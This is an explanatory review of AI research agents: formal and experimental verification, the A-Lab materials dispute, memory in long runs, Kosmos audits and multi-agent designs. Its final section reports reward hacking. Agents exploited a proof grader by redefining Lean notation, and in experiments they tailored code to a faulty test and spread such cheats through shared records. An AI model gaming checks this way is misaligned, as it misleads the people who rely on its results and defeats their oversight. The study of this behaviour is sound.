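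During a search, research agents can discard any line of proof that the kernel rejects. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for proofs that the kernel accepts, a signal that persuasive writing can't influence. Ding and colleagues describe other systems that invent conjectures, try to prove them and use the results to set themselves harder problems.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0. The statement "for all natural numbers a and b, a − b is at least 0" is therefore easy to prove in Lean. It is false for ordinary subtraction, where 2 − 5 is −3, so an agent trying to express a claim about ordinary subtraction would have a valid proof of something else. Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language needs to read the statement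 and the definitions it uses, though not necessarily the proof. They also have to judge whether the theorem is interesting.

Executable tests also give agents fast feedback on programs, equations and engineering designs. If an agent writes a sorting program, a test can run it on a thousand lists and compare the results with the correct order. A pass shows that the program works on those lists, but it might still fail on an empty list or run too slowly on a long one.

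The gap is wider when the agent offers an explanation. A fitted equation that predicts new measurements has passed a real test, but other equations may predict them equally well, as with the quadratic formula that fits Ptolemy's refraction tables. Ding and colleagues recommend asking which check supports each claim, because otherwise a strong result for one claim can make an untested claim beside it seem more credible.

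### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

The A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders with robots, shows how a feedback loop can use physical measurements and still go wrong. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Machine learning models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each compound. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which uses the angles and strengths of scattered X-rays to determine how atoms are arranged. Other models used the diffraction pattern to estimate how much of the target compound the sample contained.

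If the target made up less than half of the product, the A-Lab used the measurement to choose another recipe. When it tried to make a calcium iron phosphate, the ingredients first formed two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate and raised the yield by about 70 percent. Over 17 days it tried 353 recipes. The follow-up search improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had zero yield at first.

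The original article reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms were disordered.

Each element in an ordered crystal occupies its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two elements can be mixed across the same positions. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets can't represent a position that is half one element and half another, so its database listed only ordered versions. A known disordered compound could therefore appear in the predictions as an unknown ordered one. When the robots made the powder, the software compared its diffraction pattern with one simulated from the predicted structure and counted a close enough match as a success.

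In 2026, the A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published an *Author Correction*. It removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. The developers re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and found that X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

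The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can make predicted compounds, with a success rate of 63 percent, but not the original claim that it discovered dozens of new materials. The two sides disagree less than their numbers suggest, because the A-Lab's developers count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while their critics ask whether chemists already knew that version.

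A false success can do particular damage in this kind of loop. The A-Lab stops searching once its software concludes that a synthesis succeeded, so if that conclusion is wrong, the error remains until somebody re-examines the data. After a false failure, the lab tries another recipe and has another chance to notice the mistake.

Other materials research has the same problem with disorder. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, proposed a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which researchers then made in a disordered form. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) found that the compound was already known and was in the model's training data. In both cases, making the powder was a real physical test, but checking whether the compound was new required comparing it with known disordered compounds.

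### Strength, cost and delay

Ding and colleagues rank kinds of feedback by whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass with a wrong claim. The table broadly follows their order and adds cost and delay. Even highly ranked feedback is reliable only for the question it can answer.

| Feedback, strongest first | What a pass supports | Main gap | Cost and delay |
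|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended statement | Usually seconds or minutes; writing the formal version can take much longer |
| Executable test | The program works on the cases tested | Other cases, and whether the score matters | Five minutes a run in autoresearch, up to 19 hours at Amazon |
| Physical measurement | The sample behaved this way under these conditions | Misread data, and conditions outside the laboratory | 20 to 25 minutes a cycle for CAMEO, more than a week for Robin's cells; equipment and staff are expensive |
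| Simulation or formula | The hypothesis agrees with a model of nature | Errors in the model | From almost nothing to days of computing |
| Expert judgement | Someone with relevant knowledge finds the claim plausible | Error and disagreement | Hours to weeks of skilled work |
| Language-model judge | The claim appeals to this model | Shared errors and persuasive wording | Usually seconds and very little money |

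The A-Lab's failures are a reason to rank simulators below physical instruments, although Ding and colleagues put them on the same level. Calculations predicted that one lanthanum manganese oxide would be stable, but every attempt to make it produced a different compound of the same elements. The calculations had wrongly treated this second compound, which chemists make routinely, as highly unstable. The attempts at synthesis exposed this error, which more simulations with the same method would have repeated.

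They also rank executable tests above physical measurements because the tests run automatically and are hard for agents to game. That ranking makes sense for claims about programs, but when the claim is about a battery or a drug, even a perfect software test may only check a prediction, and someone still has to make the material or treat the cells.

Feedback that takes few resources can narrow a long list of candidates, leaving more demanding tests for those that remain. ChatBattery did this, but all of its laboratory results arrived after the search had ended. A team with the capacity for ten syntheses could instead make four candidates during the search, including one or two that the scoring formula rates poorly, and use the measurements to correct the formula before choosing the other six. This would delay the search but show whether the formula favored the right candidates.

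## Memory and shared records in long runs

An agent can use a result to revise its next hypothesis only if it still has that result when it plans the next experiment. In a short run, the result is still in the context window, but over many hours the papers, programs and logs become too long to fit. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose history grew beyond 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Research runs can grow much longer. If a scientific paper takes 10,000 tokens, an agent that reads 1,500 papers takes in 15 million tokens.

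The largest context windows hold one or two million tokens, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), but even these may be a poor substitute for a record of selected results. Models use the beginning and end of a long text well but tend to miss information in the middle, so the scaffold has to choose which stored results to show the model.

### What goes wrong in a long run

Suppose the digit-recognition agent has been running for two days. On the first morning, it added rotated copies of the training images and accuracy fell. If the scaffold has since dropped the log of that experiment, the agent may run it again. The agent also chose a small batch size because a larger one exceeded the chip's memory. If the scaffold kept the setting but not the reason, the agent will keep using small batches after it moves to a chip with more memory. An inaccurate summary can be worse than a missing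 record. If the scaffold shortens the first morning's log to "distorted images don't help", it turns the result of one run with one kind of distortion into a general rule.

Keeping every record doesn't stop agents from repeating their failures. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) reports that agents with an ever-growing memory, working on general tasks rather than research, retried failed approaches because the stored accounts of them looked relevant to the current problem. The agents also continued to give outdated notes full weight, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to 58 percent as conversations passed 100 turns.

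### One record and a later decision

A structured record keeps a result together with its conditions and its evidence. Here is an invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Distorted copies of the training images improve accuracy on new images |
| Change | Added a randomly rotated copy of each image |
| Result | Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 91.8 percent (one run) |
| Evidence file | Run 17: program and log |
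| Status | Refuted |

Thirty experiments later, accuracy has reached 99 percent on the training images but is still 93 percent on new ones. Adding distorted copies of the training images is a standard remedy, so the agent looks for earlier attempts and finds the record. The status alone would rule the idea out, and the one-line summary would have given the agent no reason to look further. But the entry covers only rotation and only one run, so the agent opens the program and finds that it rotated images by up to 180 degrees. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so some of the rotated copies had misleading labels. The agent plans another run with rotations of at most 10 degrees and narrows the old status to "refuted for large rotations".

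### Kosmos and its world model

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025 as the successor to Robin, uses a shared record called the world model to connect hundreds of tasks. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some with a data-analysis agent and some with a literature agent. It adds summaries of their results to the world model, then queries it to choose the next tasks. An agent can therefore build on another agent's result without reading that agent's whole history.

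A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, and that the system executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Once Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Each statement in them cites either a paper or a notebook (a file that contains an analysis and its output).

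In one run, Kosmos investigated why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which Alzheimer's disease affects early, become vulnerable with age. An analysis of mouse data found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in these neurons than in more resilient ones. A literature search identified its product as a flippase, an enzyme that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Further analyses found that the gene's activity fell with age, and that the activity of nine related genes also fell, so those genes were not compensating for the loss. Kosmos then proposed that the fats reach the outer surface, where they signal immune cells to engulf the neuron. It found that genes involved in this engulfing had become more active in the brain's immune cells.

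Each of these steps depended on the result of an earlier one. The evidence is still indirect, because the run measured gene activity and not the fats themselves. A second mouse dataset showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

Edison has since changed the design. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls the original version "Legacy Kosmos". In the new version, the world model is inside a persistent agent that writes code, discusses the work with the researcher and delegates tasks to other agents through shared files. The evaluations below tested the original version.

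### The expert audit

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three representative reports and asked independent scientists to check them. The counts in this table follow from the percentages they published:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

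The scientists checked data-analysis statements by analysing the dataset themselves, without seeing Kosmos's code. They checked literature statements by looking for support in published work. They judged interpretations only on whether the inference was reasonable, assuming, as instructed, that the findings behind it were correct.

A reasonable inference from a false finding would pass, so the figure for interpretations is too high as a measure of how many are correct. If 85.5 percent of the underlying findings are right and the two kinds of error are independent, only about half of the interpretations are both reasonable and based on correct findings. The sample also has only 19 statements, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent.

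A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims, so about five would be wrong at the overall error rate. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that the interpretations are weaker because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

A small outside audit, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), also had mixed results. It tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing the proposed genes with thousands of random ones. The first hypothesis was that a cell line's DNA-repair activity predicts its response to radiation, but the data covered only four cell lines, and 76 percent of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. The second was a 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer. It ranked patients by risk better than 98 percent of random scores did, but 37 percent of random scores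 had an effect on risk at least as large. Of the two genes in the third hypothesis, one was unremarkable, and the other, CDO1, predicted part of the radiation response better than 99 percent of random genes did. The audit used the same datasets as Kosmos, so it could expose weak patterns but couldn't show that strong ones hold in other data.

### Where "six months" comes from

Edison's best-known claim is that one Kosmos run does the equivalent of six months of a scientist's work. The figure comes from a questionnaire given to seven academic users after Edison ran Kosmos on their research objectives and showed them the results. Edison asked them to imagine that their laboratory had received the data on 1 January, and to estimate how long similar findings would take without AI tools. For runs of 20 cycles, the average estimate was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49.

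The form asked separately for calendar time and the number of full-time staff, so an answer of six months does not by itself mean six months of full-time work. The users had also already seen the findings, which makes it hard to judge how long the search would have taken.

Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in their announcement *Kosmos*, call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" but offer two further arguments. The first is a tally that allows 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis:

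1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 707 hours,

or about 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. This measures the volume of work, including analyses that led nowhere, and assumes that a scientist would have read all 1,500 papers.

The second argument is that three Kosmos discoveries reproduced findings that had each taken people about four months. This is better evidence because people had done the work. But Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that the scientists may not have spent all of that time on the finding. In one case, the original manuscript was also public before the training cutoff of Kosmos's models, so they may have been trained on it.

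Longer runs seem to bring diminishing returns. The users' estimates of how much work a run had done roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. Rodriques and Hinks find that Kosmos is also more likely to pursue spurious correlations in longer runs, and they expect the value of a run to start falling eventually. In one study of Alzheimer's disease, the team let Kosmos run for 35 cycles but found that the report from cycle 8 had a more coherent narrative. The team decided which results belonged together and wrote new titles and summaries based on that report. Kosmos then produced the final version from these and the results of all 35 cycles, which its world model had kept available.

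### Short cycles, resets and separate memories

BioAgents, an open-source framework from January 2026, uses a similar record but lets a researcher redirect the work every few minutes. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) calls the record a persistent world state. It holds the objective, the current hypothesis, discoveries, methods, key insights and dataset descriptions. After each cycle, one agent updates the state and another uses it to plan the next tasks. For example, if the state contains a discovery not yet checked for novelty, the planner can schedule a literature search.

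The data-analysis agent in BioAgents also keeps its own notes during a task and sorts them by type. Rules are requirements for the analysis, such as an instruction in the dataset's documentation. Other types of note cover how the data are organised, computed results and warnings. New findings can replace old notes, so the agent can replace a warning about missing values once the file has been repaired.

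In The Agentic Scientist, each parallel worker reads the shared memory and the other workers' conclusions before it starts a research cycle. At the end, it publishes its own conclusions but keeps its detailed logs in its own folder. At regular intervals, the system can archive the accumulated histories and memory and start again with only the best program. Lange and colleagues designed these resets so that old context wouldn't bias new work. A worker that has read twenty notes about the learning rate is likely to propose another experiment on it. After a reset, a worker sees only the program and may notice something else, but it may also repeat a failed experiment because the explanation is now in the archive.

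EvoScientist carries lessons from one project to the next in two memories. The ideation memory stores promising and failed research directions. The experimentation memory stores strategies for processing data and training models. When a new project begins, software compares the project's text with the stored entries and adds the two most similar ideation entries to the prompt of the agent that forms ideas. The agent that writes code receives the most similar experimentation entry.

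*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a related division of records within a project. The agents that direct the research receive a record of findings, while the agents that run experiments start each task with an empty context and receive a record of the existing code. Both designs save space in the context window, but an agent that sees only the findings may not be able to tell that a result came from faulty code.

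### How a wrong entry spreads

One of the refuted Kosmos statements is an example of how a wrong entry can arise. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a type of fat and a molecule called carnosine in one group of mice. The scientist who checked this said the agent seemed to have mixed up the values for some of the animals. The correct correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

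Suppose a summary of such a result enters a shared record as an established finding. The planner sends one agent to search the literature for a mechanism and another to search the data for related changes. The first finds a plausible mechanism, and the second finds a weak pattern that seems to fit. The record now contains three entries that appear to support each other, although all three depend on the same mistake. Kong and colleagues warn that later stages can amplify early errors in this way when a system does not preserve the evidence.

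A recorded failure can also lead later projects on similar topics to avoid an idea that the system never tested. EvoScientist records a research direction as failed if the system can't produce a working program within its budget, even though the fault may lie in the code. In the stage that implements the proposed method, only about 20 percent of attempts run successfully, and the system can make at most 12. If the attempts were independent, a sound idea would have a 7 percent chance (0.8¹²) of never running. The real chance is probably higher, because attempts at the same idea often fail for the same reason.

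Links to evidence let an agent check an entry, as in the example with the rotated digits, but they can't correct an error in the evidence itself. The false carnosine statement had a link to its notebook, but only a new analysis exposed the mistake. The Agentic Scientist uses such links to limit the role of memory in its manuscripts. Numbers must come from the original outputs, and the memory summary may only guide their interpretation. This keeps a wrong number in a note out of the paper, but a wrong explanation can still end up there.

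A status field can also slow the spread of errors. In *AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026), every method or claimed limitation enters the shared record as unverified and changes status only after a test. If the system can't reproduce a published result, it marks that result as unverified too. This works best when the planner tests unverified entries before building on them.

Some memory entries should expire. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) separates working memory, which may soon be out of date, from durable memory, which has to make sense in later sessions. A fixed expiry date would be crude, because a failed experiment can stay informative for months. The digit-recognition agent's note about batch size, for example, should instead expire when the chip changes.

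A reset removes wrong entries without anyone having to identify them, but it also discards correct ones. Some errors remain after the reset. For example, if the best program got its score from a lucky run, The Agentic Scientist still carries that program into the next round.

### Experiments that remove the memory

To test shared memory, Lange and colleagues ran their mathematics task three times with two workers that could see each other's conclusions and three times with two that could not. Sharing made the search faster and narrowed the gap between the two workers, but the difference in the best final score was not statistically significant. Each worker kept its own history in both versions, so the experiment measures the value of sharing, not of memory as a whole.

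*EvoScientist* reports larger effects, but on a weaker measure. A language model compared ideas from the full system and from a version without the ideation memory on 30 research questions. The version without memory lost 25 of the 30 comparisons on feasibility and won one. On novelty, it lost 24 and won three. When the researchers removed only the record of failed directions, the largest effect was on feasibility, with 19 losses and three wins. The model judged descriptions of the ideas, so these results show that memory made ideas look more feasible but don't show whether more of them worked.

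In a more direct test of the experimentation memory, the share of programs that ran successfully rose from 34.4 to 44.6 percent once the system had stored strategies from earlier work. In the stage that implements the new method, however, the share rose only from 20.3 to 21.6 percent. Stored strategies seem to help mainly with routine work, such as setting up a baseline, and much less with code that has no close precedent.

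Neither Kosmos nor BioAgents has a comparable result. The Kosmos evaluation compares runs of different lengths, but all of them used the world model. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only BioAgents' data-analysis agent.

Tests on other kinds of agents suggest that performance depends on which stored information an agent sees, as well as on what it stores. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), an agent carried out 93 tasks that each involved several computer applications. When its system for managing state and context was removed, success fell by 6.6 percentage points if the agent kept only the latest screenshot, and by 5.5 points if it kept every screenshot. Each version ran only once, so the 1.1-point difference between the two screenshot versions means little. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), showing an agent all its stored notes at every step worked better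 than giving it no memory, but scored 2.8 points lower than a system that chose which of the same notes to show and when.

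## Dividing the work among several agents

A shared record lets several agents work on the same project. Some developers add agents for parallel search, where agents try different ideas at the same time. Others add them for specialisation, where each agent does work that the others do badly or can't do. Many systems combine the two, which makes it easy to credit specialised roles with gains that came from trying more ideas.

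### Four arrangements

Suppose several agents share the digit-recognition project. Who sends what to whom depends on how the developer has arranged them:

| Arrangement | A typical sequence of messages |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles in order | Idea agent → experiment agent: a plan to add rotated images. Experiment agent → writing agent: the code and the log. |
| Orchestrator with subagents | Orchestrator → subagent A: a request to test rotation. Orchestrator → subagent B: a request to test a lower learning rate. A and B → orchestrator: their results. |
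| Agent team | Data specialist → network specialist: a note that the rotated images may need a larger network. Network specialist → data specialist: the enlarged network, with a request for smaller rotations. |
| Choice of the next agent during the run | Experiment agent → analysis agent: a request to explain a fall in accuracy. Analysis agent → data agent: a request to repair misleading labels. |

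With fixed roles, the developer decides in advance which agent acts next, as in FARS. An orchestrator, such as the persistent agent in the new version of Kosmos, is an agent or program that assigns tasks to other agents and collects their results. A subagent works alone on its assigned task and reports only to the orchestrator. In an agent team, the members send messages or hand over work directly to one another. In the last arrangement, the agent that has just finished chooses the next one based on the state of the project. If accuracy had gone up, the experiment agent in the table might have called the writing agent instead.

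The number of channels grows quickly when agents can message each other directly. An orchestrator with eight subagents has eight channels to manage, while nine agents that can all message each other have 9 × 8 / 2 = 36.

### Three subagents and three specialists

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent, a group of subagents and a team on a version of autoresearch adapted to a cheaper chip. All three edited the same training program, followed the keep-if-better rule and had the same kind of written memory of what had worked and failed. Each training run lasted 300 seconds in one set of experiments and 600 seconds in another.

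The single agent made one proposal per round. A round with subagents had more steps:

1. Three workers each receive their own copy of the best program so far and propose an edit without seeing the others' proposals.
2. Software rejects any program that fails a quick check for errors.
3. The remaining programs train one after another on the same chip.
4. If more than one beats the current best, a coordinator tries to merge the edits, and the merged program gets its own training run.
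5. The best program becomes the starting point for the next round. The merged program wins only if it beats every worker's version.

The team worked on a single shared copy:

1. A specialist in network architecture edits the program and leaves a note explaining the change.
2. A specialist in the optimizer and training schedule reads the code and the note, then adds an edit. A specialist in speed and memory does the same.
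3. All three take a second turn, which makes six turns in total.
4. The program goes through the error check and trains once.
5. If it crashes during training, an engineer agent attempts a repair, and the program trains again.

Over 50 rounds of 300-second runs, the subagents made seven improvements and the team made three. The single agent improved at first and then stalled.

Most of the subagents' improvements were small changes to one setting. For example, over several rounds they narrowed the network's inner layers from four times the model's width to 0.75 times. The team's improvements were more varied. One improvement changed the attention pattern (which parts of the text each layer can draw on), the learning-rate schedule and an embedding table in a single round. Testing changes together can reveal some that help only in combination. But the team also produced more broken code than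 the subagents. For example, one specialist might change the size of a layer while another wrote code that assumed the old size.

The subagents found seven improvements and the team found three in the same number of rounds, but the subagents had more attempts. In 50 rounds, three workers can make up to 150 proposals, not counting merges, while the team produces 50 finished programs. The subagents therefore found roughly one improvement per 21 proposals and the team one per 17, so the extra attempts could explain the subagents' whole lead.

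The team's variety may not come from specialisation either. Its rules call for six turns of editing before each training run, while a worker gets only one. A single agent told to change three things at once might have written equally varied programs, but Shen and colleagues did not test this. They conjecture that teams would do better on complex changes with more computing time. They report no repeat runs. Their agents used GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, which are modest models by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models might break less code.

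### Teams that organise themselves

In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), the agents decide how to divide the work. The system normally has nine agents and no orchestrator. Three analysts propose experiments and six experiment agents run them. At the start, all nine post research directions on a shared forum, criticise each other's posts and vote on whether to continue the discussion. Once a majority votes to stop, one analyst writes down who belongs to which team. In one run on the autoresearch task, the agents formed teams for architecture, the training schedule and the optimizer. If progress stalls, an analyst reopens the discussion, and the agents can merge, split or close teams.

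The system also guards against lucky results. It immediately accepts a gain of more than twice the standard deviation between runs of the same program. It accepts a smaller gain only if a second run with a new seed also beats the best program.

After 50 experiments, the team had reached a loss of 0.9777, compared with 0.9790 for a single autoresearch agent. The team got to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. The evidence that the team's final result was better is weak. Three separate runs of the team ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, and the last of these was slightly worse than the single agent's 0.9790 despite running 64 experiments. When the single agent continued to 83 experiments, it reached 0.9773.

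In a second comparison, both systems started from the team's best program and the same list of failed ideas. The team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and lowered the loss to 0.9730, although one of the seven only recalibrated the starting program's score. The single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments, mostly because it kept adjusting settings that were already well tuned. The comparison is based on only one run of each system.

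A biology task provides better evidence, in which a team of agents and a single agent each predicted how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein to its human receptor. Each system had three runs, starting from a strong published method and using the same number of experiments per run. The rank correlation between predictions and measurements averaged 0.838 for the team and 0.809 for the single agent, and all three team runs scored higher than any single-agent run.

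Gao and colleagues gave the single agent and the team the same number of experiments, but the team used more tokens. A single agent might have closed part of the gap by using the extra tokens to think between experiments.

The researchers also weakened the system in several ways on the autoresearch task. These results come from single runs, most of about 50 experiments:

| Version | Best loss |
|---|---|
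| Full system | 0.9777 |
| One autoresearch agent | 0.9790 |
| Teams copied from the full system, then fixed | 0.9794 |
| Teams formed by discussion, then fixed | 0.9806 |
| No discussion between agents | 0.9814 |
| No analysts | 0.9817 |
| Teams set in advance | 0.9833 |
| Six agents working in isolation | 0.9833 |

All the weakened versions finished behind the single agent, though the smallest gap is well within the noise. So a badly coordinated group can do worse than one agent with the same number of experiments. The isolated agents did worse because each had only about eight experiments and couldn't build on another's success. Five of the six discovered the same improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments.

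More agents did not reliably help either. Groups of two, four and nine all reached about 0.978, while a group of fourteen did worse, at 0.9821. On a version of the spike-protein task with no published method to start from, the correlation fell from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with fourteen. Nine agents did best on a drug-safety task, and the group of fourteen was not the best on any task.

Min and colleagues compared a system based on AutoScientists with a single agent in their telecom study. The five single-agent campaigns ranked a correct document first for 27.4 to 34.3 percent of queries. The three multi-agent campaigns did so for 20.4 to 26.5 percent, so the best of them scored lower than the worst single-agent campaign. These two campaigns used the same model, but the multi-agent one ran 132 experiments while the single-agent one ran 33.

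Min and colleagues conclude that the arrangement made no substantial difference to the best performance. The multi-agent system looks worse in their figures, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the multi-agent campaigns started from a smaller text model and rarely proposed replacing it, and one of them ran only four experiments. The researchers also assigned each team a fixed area of the problem, much like the version of AutoScientists with teams set in advance. Starting the agents could be difficult. The open-weight model GPT-OSS launched subagents only once in dozens of attempts, and often explained how to start the run instead of starting it.

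### Choosing the next agent during the run

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, tested whether existing research systems work better when their agents choose who acts next. They modified Agent Laboratory, EvoScientist and ARK, a research harness that people can steer. The agents, tools and underlying model stayed the same, and the researchers added three features one after another:

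- **Communication.** Agents can send each other requests and results, but the system's usual order of work still determines who acts next.
- **Choice of the next agent.** The current agent picks its successor on the basis of the files, the unresolved problems, the history of the run and the remaining budget.
- **Contracts and verification.** The chosen agent receives a contract that states its objective, the files it may read or change, and the output it must produce. A verifier then checks the files against the contract and passes a verdict to the next agent, but it can't reject the work or stop the run.

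The tasks came from published papers. Each system received a research question, related literature and raw data, but not the paper itself, and a separate model scored the result. This table gives the mean scores, with the estimated cost of model use per task in brackets:

| Version | ARK | Agent Laboratory | EvoScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 16.66 ($69) | 5.47 ($7) | 15.99 ($15) |
| With communication | 17.40 ($89) | 9.63 ($5) | 12.07 ($25) |
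| With choice of the next agent | 18.42 ($64) | 12.08 ($4) | 18.53 ($50) |
| With contracts and verification | 17.98 ($97) | 9.88 ($4) | 15.96 ($52) |

Choosing the next agent gave the highest mean score in all three systems, and adding contracts and verification lowered it. Choosing the next agent also reduced the cost of Agent Laboratory but more than tripled that of EvoScientist, which already had some flexibility.

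The evidence is limited. The researchers ran each version only once per task, with ten tasks for Agent Laboratory and EvoScientist and five for ARK, so a single task can change the mean considerably. EvoScientist's gain from choosing the next agent was 2.55 points, but it would have been about 0.7 without one mathematics task. Agent Laboratory's gain of 6.61 would fall to about 4.6 without a physics task on which the unmodified version scored zero.

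Letting the system choose which agent to call next can help. In one EvoScientist run recorded by Liu and colleagues, a reviewing agent noticed that the report file was almost empty, although the code, analyses and figures existed. The system then called a debugging agent, which produced a 337-line report.

However, a correct diagnosis doesn't always lead to action. In another run, which used contracts and verification, the reviewer found that the report gave a standard error of 0.011 while the data gave 0.015. The planning agent identified a likely cause and proposed changes to the code. It then remained in charge until the run reached its limit, and no scientific file changed in six consecutive turns.

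Agents can also agree to approve work that doesn't answer the question. In a neuroscience task, EvoScientist's reviewer gave the work 8 out of 10 after checking that the numbers, code and report matched. The work scored low in the external evaluation because the report left out comparisons that the task required.

Contracts might be expected to prevent this kind of drift, and on a second benchmark they did bring the largest average gain, 25.9 points compared with 18.1 for choice alone. But this benchmark had only five tasks, and on one of them Agent Laboratory's score rose from 0 to 100 with contracts, while EvoScientist's fell from 12.5 to 0.

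### How cheating spreads

Agents that learn from each other's successes can also copy each other's ways of cheating. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 open problems in mathematics, and an automatic grader checked their proofs. According to the company's account, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents had correctly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one of them found a flaw in the grader. In the next 27 minutes, the group used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved.

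The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains how the agents cheated. The grader blocked four Lean commands but allowed agents to define their own notation. An agent could leave a theorem's text unchanged but redefine its symbols, making the theorem trivially true. A proof checker can't detect this change in meaning. The platform automatically published every accepted proof, and other agents found the false ones while looking for useful techniques.

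*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

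When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

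Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to test whether the label mattered. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Agents seem to treat a label of acceptance as permission to cheat, but even a rejected cheat contains code that passes the test.

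Warnings helped most when they came early. When the record had no labels, an honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats among 84 agents from 54 to 18. After the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating could carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39 percent. Starting with a new context may therefore remove bad habits as well as outdated information.

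Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

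In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often research agents cheat in normal use, but they show that when agents share a record, one mistake by an evaluator can lead to many. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Isolated subagents are less exposed to this problem because they don't see each other's work, but they also miss each other's real discoveries.

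### When extra agents repay their cost

A fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget as the group. Many studies don't do this, according to *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which audits nine studies of systems whose agents discuss or combine answers. In 123 comparisons, the group beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the group's lead disappeared when the model could answer several times independently and combine the results, for example by majority vote.

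One of the nine studies compared these methods across 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single answer was correct 67.0 percent of the time, and a debate among five agents was correct 71.5 percent of the time. A simple vote among the five agents before the debate was correct 74.7 percent of the time, so debating lowered the group's average accuracy.

Discussion is also expensive because each agent has to read what the others wrote. Suppose K agents talk for T rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads the other agents' previous messages. If r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the debate costs as much as

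KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20 answers. With ten agents it is 20 + 45 = 65, so doubling the group more than triples the cost.

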